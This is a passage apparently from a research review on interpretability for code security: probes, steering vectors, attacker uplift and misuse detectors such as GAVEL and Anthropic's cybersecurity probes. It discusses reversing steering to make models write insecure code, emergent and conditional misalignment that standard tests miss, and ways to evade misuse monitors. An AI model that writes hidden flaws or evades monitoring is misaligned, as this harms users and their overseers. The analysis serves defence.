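| Type of flaw | Vulnerable: hints | Vulnerable: fine-tuning | Joint score: hints | Joint score: fine-tuning | Joint score: DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
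| Path traversal | 21.4% | 25.7% | 40.4 | 39.3 | 43.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 15.7% | 70.6% | 72.8 | 21.3 | 79.1 |
| Code injection | 25.5% | 47.1% | 10.2 | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Certificate checks | 9.8% | 19.6% | 30.0 | 41.0 | 56.0 |
| Deserialization | 11.8% | 23.5% | 13.8 | 34.5 | 94.1 |

DuoSteer has the highest joint score throughout, but the scores understate how competitive hints are. Hints reduced path traversal and code injection flaws more than DuoSteer did. For cross-site scripting, their joint score was within about six points of DuoSteer's, a difference of about three tasks, and more of the programs worked (86.3% against 82.3%). Hints also need no setup and work with models whose activations only the developer can change. Their weakness is correctness, especially in deserialization, where only 15.7% of the programs worked.

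Yan and Yao also tuned DuoSteer separately for each vulnerability type, while the hints came from a ready-made catalogue. Combining DuoSteer with the hints worked better than DuoSteer alone for path traversal and code injection, the types where steering had the least effect. For deserialization, the combination reached only 52.6 because the hints again reduced correctness.

### Few tasks, and settings chosen on the test

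There were 70 tasks for path traversal and 51 for each of the other vulnerability types, so one task can change a score by up to two points. Zero vulnerable programs out of 51 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. For Llama, the 95% confidence interval for the change in joint score excludes zero only for cross-site scripting and deserialization. Yan and Yao also count certificate checks as significant, with a p-value of 0.04, although the interval of −1.9 to +37.1 points includes zero.

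They chose the number of heads and the two strengths by trying settings on the test tasks themselves, which favours DuoSteer. They acknowledge this and repeated the selection for Llama on 100 separate pairs per type. The gain stayed at 73.3 points for deserialization but fell from 38.4 to 35.2 for cross-site scripting and from 4.7 to 0.9 for code injection. The average gain over the five types fell from 25.5 to 22.7 points, so the choice of settings explains little of the main result.

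Random sampling has a larger effect. The figures above come from a model that always picks the most likely token. When it chose tokens with some randomness, as chat systems usually do, DuoSteer's joint score for deserialization fell from 94.1 to 39.6. That was still about four times the unsteered model's 9.7, since unsteered programs also failed much more often with random sampling. The score for cross-site scripting was only slightly lower, at 74.1.

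### One scanner for labels and scores

CodeQL sorted the training programs into safe and vulnerable and also scored the steered programs. The security vector therefore points towards code that CodeQL doesn't flag. If CodeQL misses a dangerous way of loading data, the vector can push the model towards it, and the result still counts as a success. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives an example of command injection that CodeQL's rules for that flaw missed.

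A different method shows how large the effect can be. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran scanners while a model was writing code and gave it their alerts. The share of working programs without scanner alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons on one benchmark. A separate judge, itself a language model, confirmed a significant gain in the share of working, secure programs in only 2 of them. The scanners were Semgrep and Bandit, and the models received the alerts directly, so the discrepancy for DuoSteer could well be smaller.

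Broken code inflates security rates too. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that 66.3% of the programs written with SVEN passed CodeQL, but only 7.0% passed every scanner and also worked. DuoSteer is less exposed to this problem because Yan and Yao also measured correctness. Their GPT-4.1 judge agreed with a human on 467 of 500 programs. Unit tests, available for three of the types, show each change going in the same direction, but with a smaller improvement for deserialization (62.7% to 88.2%).

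The deserialization result is probably real, since avoiding `pickle` removes a well-understood danger, but the drop to zero needs a check that doesn't rely on CodeQL. SecCodePLT's security tests could provide one where they exist.

### A second model, and the need to know the flaw

Yan and Yao repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with 2,500 new pairs written by that model:

| Type of flaw | Vulnerable: unsteered | Vulnerable: DuoSteer | Change in joint score |
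|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 28.6% | 25.7% | +6.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 27.5% | 2.0% | +20.1 |
| Code injection | 23.5% | 11.8% | +13.8 |
| Certificate checks | 19.6% | 19.6% | +5.9 in working programs, +4.7 in joint score |
| Deserialization | 35.3% | 11.8% | +14.0 |

Every joint score improved, but only the interval for cross-site scripting excludes zero. The share of vulnerable programs fell by an average of 12.7 points, about half the drop for Llama, but Qwen started from a lower rate. Path traversal again improved very little, although Qwen wrote this flaw more often than any except unsafe deserialization. This makes it more likely that fixed vectors are poorly suited to path traversal in particular.

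Neither model has more than 8 billion parameters, and Yan and Yao leave open whether larger ones have similar heads.

In the tests, each task was labeled with its type of flaw, and the model received the vectors and strengths for that type. A developer who asks for a function to load user settings doesn't say whether the risk is deserialization or path traversal. A coding tool would have to identify the likely flaw first, perhaps with probes that detect each type, like those Yu and colleagues used. Probes may be accurate enough for choosing which correction to apply, even if they are poor for finding which heads to change.

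## What attackers could gain from the same findings

How much an attacker gains from steering vectors and probes depends on what access they require, how large their effect is, and whether the attacker could get the same result without interpretability.

### A coding assistant that writes flawed code

An attacker could alter an open-weight coding model so that it leaves more flaws in the programs it writes, then offer it to developers as a free assistant. The attacker would have to control the copy developers use, either by running it as a service or by getting them to install it. The flaws would then spread into other people's software, where the attacker would still have to find and exploit them.

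Reversed steering could do this, but its measured effect is small. Wendlinger and colleagues show a task in which Llama 3.1 has to record a share purchase in a database. The model uses `?` placeholders when the security vector is added, but when the vector is subtracted it pastes the values into the query, as the vulnerable `find_user` does. The effect across all 91 tasks is weaker than this example suggests. On average over the six models, about 71% of programs passed their unit tests with or without reversed steering, which lowered the share of passing programs that were secure from 56.4% to 53.7%. Developers would probably notice no loss of quality, but the attacker would gain only about three insecure programs per hundred working ones, in addition to the 44 or so that the unaltered models already write.

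Asking a model for flawed code requires the same control over the service as steering it, but less work. Whoever runs the service can put the request in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation. Llama 3.1 8B, at least, can comply, since Yan and Yao got some of their vulnerable training programs by asking it for the flaw. A prompt can also have a larger effect than a steering vector. In Wendlinger and colleagues' tests, a comment asking for secure code raised Llama 3.1's security rate from 65.2% to 70.7%, while steering raised it only to 66.5%, although the comment also broke more programs. A request for insecure code may work differently. A researcher could test this by running the same tasks with an instruction, a reversed vector and a fine-tuned model.

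Fine-tuning takes only a little more preparation. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code in 43 steps, adjusting only a small set of additional weights. Wendlinger and colleagues needed about 50 pairs and no training for their steering vector. Steering is therefore quicker to set up than fine-tuning, and it is easy to switch on and off, but an instruction has both advantages too.

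### Whether insecure training gives itself away

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can have a side effect that would expose the tampering. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to give users insecure code without warning them. According to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the users in the training examples had asked for it for teaching.

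Users would soon notice a tampered assistant that behaved this way, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that most don't. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. They also point out that the original study's best-known figure, about 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions chosen after the results were known. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

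The two open models that showed a consistent effect each have more than 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest there may be a size threshold. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) partly fits this, since it reports the effect in two Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion parameters and in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. However, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was among the most affected models in the original study, so size can't be the whole explanation.

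This side effect also appears late, which limits its value as a warning. In the seven training runs that led to broad misalignment, the models had already learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein present this as good news for developers, who can stop training early and keep a well-behaved model. For someone checking a downloaded assistant, it means normal answers to general questions are poor evidence that the code it writes is safe.

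Standard tests can miss the misalignment even when it is present. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They then asked the usual test questions twice, once as they stood and once with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string:

| Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | With Python format, 20% insecure code in training | With Python format, 90% insecure code in training |
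|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations also remained misaligned, but only on code-like prompts. After training on the teaching version of the data, GPT-4.1 showed misalignment when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. The original study had found no effect from that data set. A useful check of a coding assistant would therefore include questions that look like programming tasks, and would test the code it writes for flaws.

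It isn't clear whether reversed steering has the same side effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which a single steering vector caused broad misalignment, and Giordani found a direction in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that is active on both insecure code and harmful answers. But neither result shows that subtracting Wendlinger and colleagues' security vector would make a model misbehave outside programming.

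### Ranking functions for inspection

An attacker looking for unknown flaws in a public project could score every function with a probe and inspect the highest-scoring ones first. The attacker would need only the source code and an open-weight model. As in the earlier example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 that flags about a tenth of the functions would catch about 23% of the flaws.

Sorting functions by length may work better. Bian and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.813 for length alone, which, assuming the same bell curves, means that the longest tenth or so of the functions contain about half of the flaws. The comparison is biased towards length, because the 0.65 comes from the harder task of telling vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, and because long functions take longer to inspect. Even so, an attacker can get a head start of this size without using a model or its activations.

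Attackers could also use these findings to evade a detector. If the detector relies on features unrelated to the flaw, someone who knows this could make flawed code look harmless, whether or not they use interpretability.

### Finding security fixes that nobody has announced

The vulnerability direction needs two versions of the code to achieve its high ranking rates, and every commit in a public repository supplies them. If developers fix a vulnerability without announcing it, an attacker who recognises the fix learns about a flaw that still exists in every copy users have not updated.

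This gap can be long. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) describes a fix that developers committed in May 2023 without announcing that it concerned security, and most users didn't install it promptly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls et al., 2026) cites a median delay of 25 days between a patch and its public advisory. Many fixes never get an advisory.

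Melo and colleagues did not test whether their vulnerability direction can find such fixes. The inference that it can is shaky, because an attacker would have to pick out the security fixes from a much larger number of commits that add features, rename variables or correct ordinary bugs.

Loose and colleagues studied how well models can identify security fixes among commits, using fine-tuned models instead of probes. They merged 20 data sets with more than 180,000 commits and trained 270 models with 125 million to 80 billion parameters. When the models saw only the code changes, and no project appeared in both training and test data, every model missed at least 80% of the security fixes at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Larger models did better, but adding context from the rest of the program did not reliably improve results. The researchers' error analysis suggests that the decisive evidence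 often lies outside the changed lines.

A detector that misses 80% of security fixes fails a company that has to install every important one, but it could still help an attacker, who may need to find only one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commits are security fixes. A detector performing at the limit that Loose and colleagues found would flag 20 of them, along with about 50 other commits. The attacker could then read about 70 commits instead of 10,000, and more than a quarter of those 70 would be security fixes.

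The same bell-curve assumptions as in the code-review example give an estimate for the vulnerability direction. A typical repair moves the score by 1.13 times the spread of ordinary changes, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% puts the cut-off at 2.58 times the spread. The share of fixes beyond the cut-off is

$$1 - \Phi(2.58 - 1.13) \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 of the 100 fixes, with the same 50 false alarms. That is fewer than the best fine-tuned detectors might find. The true figure could be lower still if the direction partly tracks added code, because many commits that add features would then look like repairs.

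Reading commit messages is a simpler way to find fixes, and it is often enough. Loose and colleagues found that models trained on commit messages alone did almost as well as models that saw the whole commit. A signal from the code would be most useful when a developer has deliberately written an uninformative message, because reading the message won't help then.

Many updates also reach users only as compiled programs. *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection* (Li, 2025) tested 19 code models on 19,448 compiled patches and found that the models identified security fixes poorly with prompting alone. Models fine-tuned on pseudo-code, an approximate reconstruction of the source, were on average 17 percentage points more accurate than those fine-tuned on machine instructions.

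### Predicting flaws without seeing the code

A probe needs code to process, but the code behind most websites is private. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Yamin and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting a site's flaws from its visible features and the name of the model that wrote its code. The idea is that a model tends to build a given feature, such as a password reset form, in much the same way each time, repeating its mistakes.

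They had six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write 1,050 programs for five kinds of website. Scanners then listed the flaws in the server code. For each model, the researchers scored the association between a feature $f$ and a flaw $r$ as

$$S(f, r) = \log \frac{P(r \mid f)}{P(r)}$$

If a flaw occurs in 10% of all programs but in 40% of those with a password reset form, its score for that feature is $\log 4$. A flaw equally common everywhere scores zero. For each feature, a lookup table stores the highest-scoring flaws, with a penalty for flaws already listed under other features.

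A prediction succeeds if the scanner found at least one of the listed flaws. In the best case, the table for Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 94% of the internal business tools and covered 93% of their flaws, although the table came entirely from other kinds of website.

These rates probably overstate what an attacker could do. Neither measure counts wrong predictions, so adding guesses to a list can't lower its score. The main results also include no comparison with a list of the most common website flaws, which an attacker could try without knowing the model. An automatic analysis identified the supposedly visible features by searching the source code for markers such as `@app.route`. In Python web programs, that marker is in the server code, which visitors can't see.

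Kordonsky and colleagues also conclude that a model is easier to attack if it repeats the same flaws when a task is reworded. Their figures don't show this. The last column averages their success rates on unseen programs over the five kinds of website, with CodeQL as the scanner:

| Model | Flaws that recur when the task is reworded | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | 35.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.8% | 60% |
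| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.1% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% | 85% |
| Grok | 12.0% | 77% |

Grok repeats itself least and is about as predictable as Composer, which repeats itself most. The study used five test tasks per kind of website, so the differences could easily be due to chance, but it gives good evidence that models repeat mistakes. The method would appeal to attackers mainly because it works on software from closed models, whose activations they can't access.

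### Models that find and exploit flaws by themselves

The strongest alternative to a probe is to ask a capable model to look for flaws and let it run the code. KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, an NPR report from April 2026, describes how quickly this became practical. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool cURL, received 185 security reports in 2025. Fewer than 5% described real security problems, and he believed AI had written many of the bad ones. In early 2026, about one report in ten described a real vulnerability, and most of the others described real bugs. His team fixed more vulnerabilities in three months than in either of the two previous years.

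The same month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The company limited access to about 50 organisations. But weaker models were already finding real flaws. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used an older model and a fairly simple prompt to find vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

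Models have been less reliable at exploiting flaws than at finding them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports an early success in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of unpatched flaws that had already been publicly disclosed, while GPT-3.5, open models and commercial scanners exploited none.

Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, set a harder test that resembles the search for unannounced fixes. An agent received the old and the patched version of a compiled program, with no source code and no description of the flaw. To show that it had found the flaw, it had to produce an input that triggered a failure in the old version and not in the new one. To show that it could exploit the flaw, it had to break into a running copy of the old program and read a secret file. The researchers then checked the record of each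 apparent success, to make sure that the agent hadn't taken a shortcut through the test environment. There were 100 tasks from 53 real projects:

| Model | Found the flaw | Exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

The agents found the relevant change among many others and worked out what was wrong with the code. The median task involved a program with 2,794 functions and a source update that changed 1,003 lines. A vulnerability direction could at most help an attacker with the first step, by pointing to some of the changed functions.

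The patched version helped the strongest agent, GPT-5.6. On 20 of the tasks, it succeeded at 2 without the patched version and 5 with it. When the researchers switched on standard protections that compilers can add to a program, GPT-5.6 repeated only 2 of its 20 successes.

The test's design limits what we can conclude about real attacks. Every pair contained a security fix, so the agents didn't have to find one among ordinary updates, which is the task Loose and colleagues studied. The flaws come from public collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Wijayadi and colleagues also had special access to models with their safeguards switched off, which most attackers would not have.

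Safeguards are less effective on open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Yahoo and Facebook, told NPR that this would become a serious problem once open-weight models could write working exploits. In Wijayadi and colleagues' test, Kimi K3, whose weights are public, found almost two thirds of the flaws but exploited none.

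Internal signals could still save such agents some work. Wijayadi and colleagues allowed about 1,000 model calls per task, so checking every update to every program this way would be expensive. Attackers could use a probe, which takes little compute, to decide which updates an agent examines first, much as Lbath and Amini plan to do for defenders. This would make an existing attack cheaper, but the saving is hard to estimate because no published test of the direction includes ordinary commits.

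### Whether anyone has used internal signals in an attack

The studies of probes, vulnerability directions and steering describe no real attack that used a model's internal signals. They are laboratory experiments, however, and a case would be more likely to appear in a report on an actual break-in. Even there, it would be hard to recognise. A victim who finds an SQL injection can't tell from the code whether a steering vector, malicious fine-tuning or an ordinary mistake caused it. An attacker who used a probe to choose a target would leave no sign of the probe in the attack. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence. A better reason to doubt that such attacks are common is that attackers have easier methods for most of these purposes:

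| Possible use | Access needed | Measured effect | Alternative without interpretability | Added advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed steering of a coding assistant | Control of the copy that developers use | Secure share of working programs falls by 2.7 points on average | Instructions or fine-tuning, with the same access | Small: quick to set up, but so is an instruction |
| Ranking functions for inspection | Source code and an open-weight model | AUROC of about 0.65 for single C functions | Sorting by length, or asking a capable model | Small: a cheap first pass |
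| Finding unannounced security fixes | Public commits and an open-weight model | Not tested; about 7% of fixes at 0.5% false alarms under the bell-curve assumptions | Commit messages, fine-tuned detectors, agents that compare versions | Uncertain: could reduce the cost of running agents |
| Evading a detector | Some knowledge of the detector | Not measured for attacks on probes | Also possible without interpretability | Unclear |

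## Whether defenders gain more, and what researchers should publish

An attacker and a defender who run the same probe on the same function get the same score. Defenders may still gain more because they can read private source code, review every change before release, repair what they find, and build checks into the models they run. The value of each advantage depends on the software.

### Where defenders have an advantage

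A probe needs source code, and usually only the owner has the source of a bank's internal systems or a closed commercial product. A better probe therefore mainly helps the owner of such software. Attackers can probe open-source code too, and Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in February 2026 that it runs everywhere from company systems to critical infrastructure. Attackers may also be able to find flaws without the source. In Wijayadi and colleagues' test, agents found most of the flaws in compiled programs when they had a patched version for comparison.

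Defenders can also score a code change before it ships, but in an open-source project, attackers can see the change as soon as it is public. Reviewing changes also does little about flaws already in the code. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that nobody had noticed for 27 years.

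Attackers and defenders can both use a project's past security fixes to find flaws that remain. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code of GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. Random testing and manual analysis turned up nothing significant, so the model read the project's history and found a commit related to security. It then found another place that called the same function without the commit's protection, and built a file that crashes the program. The history is public, so an attacker with a similar model could have done the same.

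Only defenders can repair the flaw, which is probably their biggest advantage. But many open-source projects have only a few volunteers to write repairs, or no active maintainer. Carlini and colleagues confirmed more than 500 serious flaws. At first their own researchers checked each one and wrote the patches by hand, but they needed outside help as the number grew. The backlog was larger with Mythos Preview, which produced reports of thousands of serious flaws. When the DeepLearning.AI article appeared, 99% of these were still unaddressed, and Anthropic had not yet said how many it had validated.

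Users then have to install the patch, and until they do, attackers can use it to find the flaw. Researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this custom can survive how quickly language models find flaws and how many they find.

Defenders can also steer their own coding assistants towards secure code or check everything the assistants write. This protects only the code that passes through those assistants, not older programs, and an attacker's own model won't have the checks.

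### How the balance shifts with scale

Although an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, better tools for everyone don't always favour attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the effect depends on how much effort both sides already make. In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, more investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

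A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each flaw with probability $p_a$ and defenders with probability $p_d$, independently of each other. Defenders get a share $r$ of the flaws they find repaired on users' machines in time. The average number of flaws that attackers can use is then

$$100\,p_a\,(1 - r\,p_d)$$

If both sides have equally good tools, the numbers are:

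| Share of flaws each side finds | All repaired in time | 90% repaired in time | 50% repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

If every flaw that defenders find is repaired in time, the danger grows until each side finds half of the flaws, then shrinks. If only a fraction $r$ of their discoveries is repaired in time, the danger peaks later, when each side finds a fraction $p = 1/(2r)$ of the flaws. When $r$ is one half, the peak is at 100%, so better tools for both sides never make the program safer. The speed of repair therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the detector.

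Even in the best case, where both sides find 99% of the flaws and every repair arrives in time, there is a 63% chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw. To get this chance below 5%, both sides would have to find about 99.95% of the flaws.

The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is probably too pessimistic. Two people who use the same model will often find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first can fix much of what an attacker would find later. The calculation also gives every flaw the same value, although some are useless to an attacker.

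Even a small improvement in probes that is available to everyone can therefore help either attackers or defenders. In a neglected program where both sides find 5% of the flaws, doubling that to 10% raises the number of usable flaws from about 5 to 9, even if defenders repair every flaw they find. In a well-maintained program, going from 90% to 95% lowers the number from 9 to about 5. These percentages cover all of a side's tools, so a weak probe matters less where capable agents already search the code.

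### What closed weights change

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao list lack of access to activations as an obstacle to using their steering method on closed models. Without that access, an attacker can't subtract a security vector from someone else's commercial assistant, but an outside defender can't add one either.

Wiryadi proposes having an open-weight model review the code. This lets anyone, including attackers, rank functions by risk even when another model's weights are closed.

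Only the company that runs a closed model can read its activations during every customer's conversation and use them to detect misuse. With an open-weight model, a user can run a copy without the monitoring. A misuse probe estimates whether the model is helping with something harmful, such as writing malware, whereas the probes discussed so far estimate whether a piece of code has a flaw.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity probes

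Carlini and colleagues announced such probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6. The probes are specific to cybersecurity and measure the model's activations as it writes a response. Anthropic said that it might use them to block traffic in real time, and acknowledged that this would hinder legitimate research and some defensive work. Fortune (2026) also reported the plan. The announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the probes miss or how many defenders they flag.

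Anthropic used probes on Claude Mythos Preview only for monitoring. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity part of the model's system card, a probe's alarm did not block the exchange, because only vetted defenders had access.

Claude Fable 5, released to the general public, has classifiers that do block requests. Anthropic describes these as AI systems that accompany the model, without saying whether they read its activations. They sort requests into four groups:

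| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
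| Benign | Secure coding, repairing known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The only figure for disruption is Anthropic's statement, reported by The Hacker News (2026), that fewer than 5% of all sessions trigger a fallback. In a fallback, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms, and it covers other fields besides cybersecurity. We can also learn little from it about the people most affected, because if 3% of sessions concerned security, the classifiers could interrupt every one of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

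The Hacker News reports that an outside tester got no help from Fable 5 with harmful single-turn requests, even when using 30 publicly known techniques for evading safeguards. That is encouraging, but an attacker can spread a task over many requests that look harmless.

Some errors are unavoidable however good the classifier is. A company's security team and an attacker can both paste in a function and ask for its flaws. If their text is identical, the model's activations are identical too, and no probe can tell the two users apart. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. The model's developer therefore has to combine the probe with checks on users or decide which kinds of work to refuse to everyone.

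Anthropic has since changed that decision. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model may look for flaws in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs. This rule favours defenders of closed software, who have the source code when attackers usually don't. It doesn't favour either side for open-source software, because both have the source. Anthropic adopted the same rule for Fable 5.1, with a wider safety margin that still blocks some benign requests.

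### GAVEL, a public alternative

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) presents a misuse detector whose code and data anyone can download. It is trained to detect 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat or creating content, and combines these in logical rules instead of using a separate probe for each kind of misuse. The rule for SQL injection raises an alarm if the elements "SQL query crafting" and "incorrect SQL syntax" both occur in a conversation. This rule is meant to catch a user who wants help attacking a database, not a model that writes the vulnerable `find_user`.

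GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short examples for each element. The researchers then told the monitored model to think about the element while revising each example, and recorded the outputs of its attention layers as it wrote. They trained a small recurrent network on these outputs to estimate which elements are present. The rules apply after detection, so a company can change a rule without retraining the network.

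The test for each kind of misuse used 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. These are the SQL injection results with Mistral-7B as the monitored model. The share of misuse caught follows from the published balanced accuracy and false-alarm rate:

| Detector | AUROC | Misuse caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.98 | 88% | 0% |
| One activation classifier per kind of misuse | 0.99 | 97% | 3% |
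| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.93 | 86% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.76 | 81% | 3% |

For SQL injection, GAVEL's rules are not clearly better than an ordinary activation classifier, which catches more misuse but raises a few false alarms. The rules have a much clearer advantage for phishing, where the ordinary classifier flags 35% of the harmless conversations and GAVEL flags almost none.

False alarms are more common in ordinary conversations than these results suggest. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of samples from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues with an AI assistant, and 0.8% of samples from a collection of everyday dialogues. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attempt at misuse and the detector catches 88% of such attempts, about one alarm in 100 would be real at the higher rate and about one in 10 at the lower rate. A company could use these alarms to choose which conversations to check more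 closely, but blocking every flagged conversation would annoy a lot of users.

GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, so real attackers may be harder to recognise. But when the researchers hid harmful requests among harmless chatter, GAVEL still caught more than 85% in every category, while GPT-4, reading only the text, fell to 12% in one category and 15% in another. The monitoring adds less than 1% to the time needed for each token.

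Rozenfeld and colleagues hope that organisations will share rules, as they already do for detecting intrusions into computer networks. Shared rules let outsiders measure the errors, which no outsider can do with Anthropic's probes. They also let an attacker privately test requests against the detector until one gets through. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because suppressing the element "threaten" tends to spoil a scam that depends on threats, but they have left such attacks for later work. In July, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) still described GAVEL as a research project.

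### When publication helps defenders

Security researchers have argued for decades over whether publishing a flaw helps or harms security. Anthropic cites the field's usual answer, that a published report helps defenders, who learn what to repair, more than it helps attackers. It also notes that the US government has long taken a similar position.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying that answer to AI research without checking whether the same conditions hold. Publication helps attackers less if they already have the knowledge or would soon find it themselves. It helps defenders more if they can turn the knowledge into effective protection that reaches the people who need it. A flaw in `find_user` often meets these conditions, since its owner can fix it by changing two lines.

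The usual argument for disclosure, that it leads to a repair, doesn't apply to a vulnerability direction. Nobody can repair an open-weight model so that its activations stop distinguishing vulnerable code from fixed code, and nobody would want to, since defenders need the same signal. Copies that people have already downloaded would remain in any case.

Shevlane and Dafoe's other condition favours publication. Attackers can compute such a direction themselves and have easier ways to do most of what it offers, so publishing it adds little to their abilities. Defenders gain a review tool that needs little compute, and they can test whether it works. Reversed steering has no obvious defensive use except in research, but its effect is so small that keeping it secret would achieve little.

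In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) considered a different risk, that a better understanding of neural networks could help companies make models more capable faster than it helps make them safe. They found no general answer and recommended deciding case by case whether to publish. Researchers would publish work with little potential to increase capabilities, and would first show riskier work to a small group of trusted people.

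This concern applies to some work on code security. Melo and colleagues suggest using their vulnerability direction as a training reward to push models towards safer code. The same reward might make a model better at recognising flaws in general, which would also make it more useful to attackers. Nobody has shown that this works, and companies have more direct ways to train such skills, so the possibility is a weak reason for secrecy at present.

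### What three papers say about their own risks

| Paper | Risk that its researchers name | Their response | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | The direction could make it cheaper to choose code to inspect for flaws | Present the work as a defensive resource, not an attack toolkit | Plan to release code, stored activations and analysis scripts |
| Yan and Yao | Reversing the security vector could produce more vulnerable code | Release it "strictly for defensive deployment" and advise against reversing it | Data and code in a public repository |
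| Al Atiiq and colleagues | Attackers could exploit the detector's blind spots | Recommend tests with deliberate attacks and continuous monitoring | Code in a public repository |

All three teams chose openness, but only Al Atiiq and colleagues say that the benefits outweigh the risks. None measured the misuse they describe. Yan and Yao could have run their 274 test tasks with the sign of the vector reversed, as Wendlinger and colleagues did with theirs. A public repository also can't restrict its users to defence, so their condition is only a request.

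Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the attack on their detector in two ways, and only one fits their theory that the model detects signs of safety. In their discussion, they warn of "safety mimicry", in which an attacker adds useless checks to make vulnerable code look safe. In their broader impact statement, they warn about vulnerable code that avoids triggering the safety patterns, which by their own account the model would flag. Neither is an established method of evasion. Testing the detector on vulnerable code with added checks would have given defenders more information than the warning does.

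### What withholding a vector would achieve

The most obvious precaution would be to publish the method and keep the vectors private. This would delay an attacker very little, because a vulnerability direction is only the difference between two averages. The C pairs that Melo and colleagues used contain 3,236 pieces of code. At an assumed 500 tokens each, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about

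$$2 \times 7\times10^{9} \times 3{,}236 \times 500 \approx 2.3\times10^{16}$$

arithmetic operations to process them all. A data-centre graphics processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second finishes in about four minutes. An attacker could probably get by with far fewer pairs, since about 50 were enough for Wendlinger and colleagues. Anyone with Melo and colleagues' stored activations wouldn't even have to run the model.

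Withholding the pairs of flawed and repaired code would hinder attackers more, but SVEN, PrimeVul and CVEfixes are already public, and every public repository contains more repairs. Yan and Yao's method is harder to reproduce because it needs thousands of new programs and many knockout tests, but they ran it on a single graphics processor. A capable attacker could repeat it, though someone who only wants flawed code would do better to ask a model for it.

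Withholding Al Atiiq and colleagues' scripts or Melo and colleagues' stored activations would also make it harder for other researchers to discover that a supposed defence doesn't work, and would delay attackers by only minutes or days.

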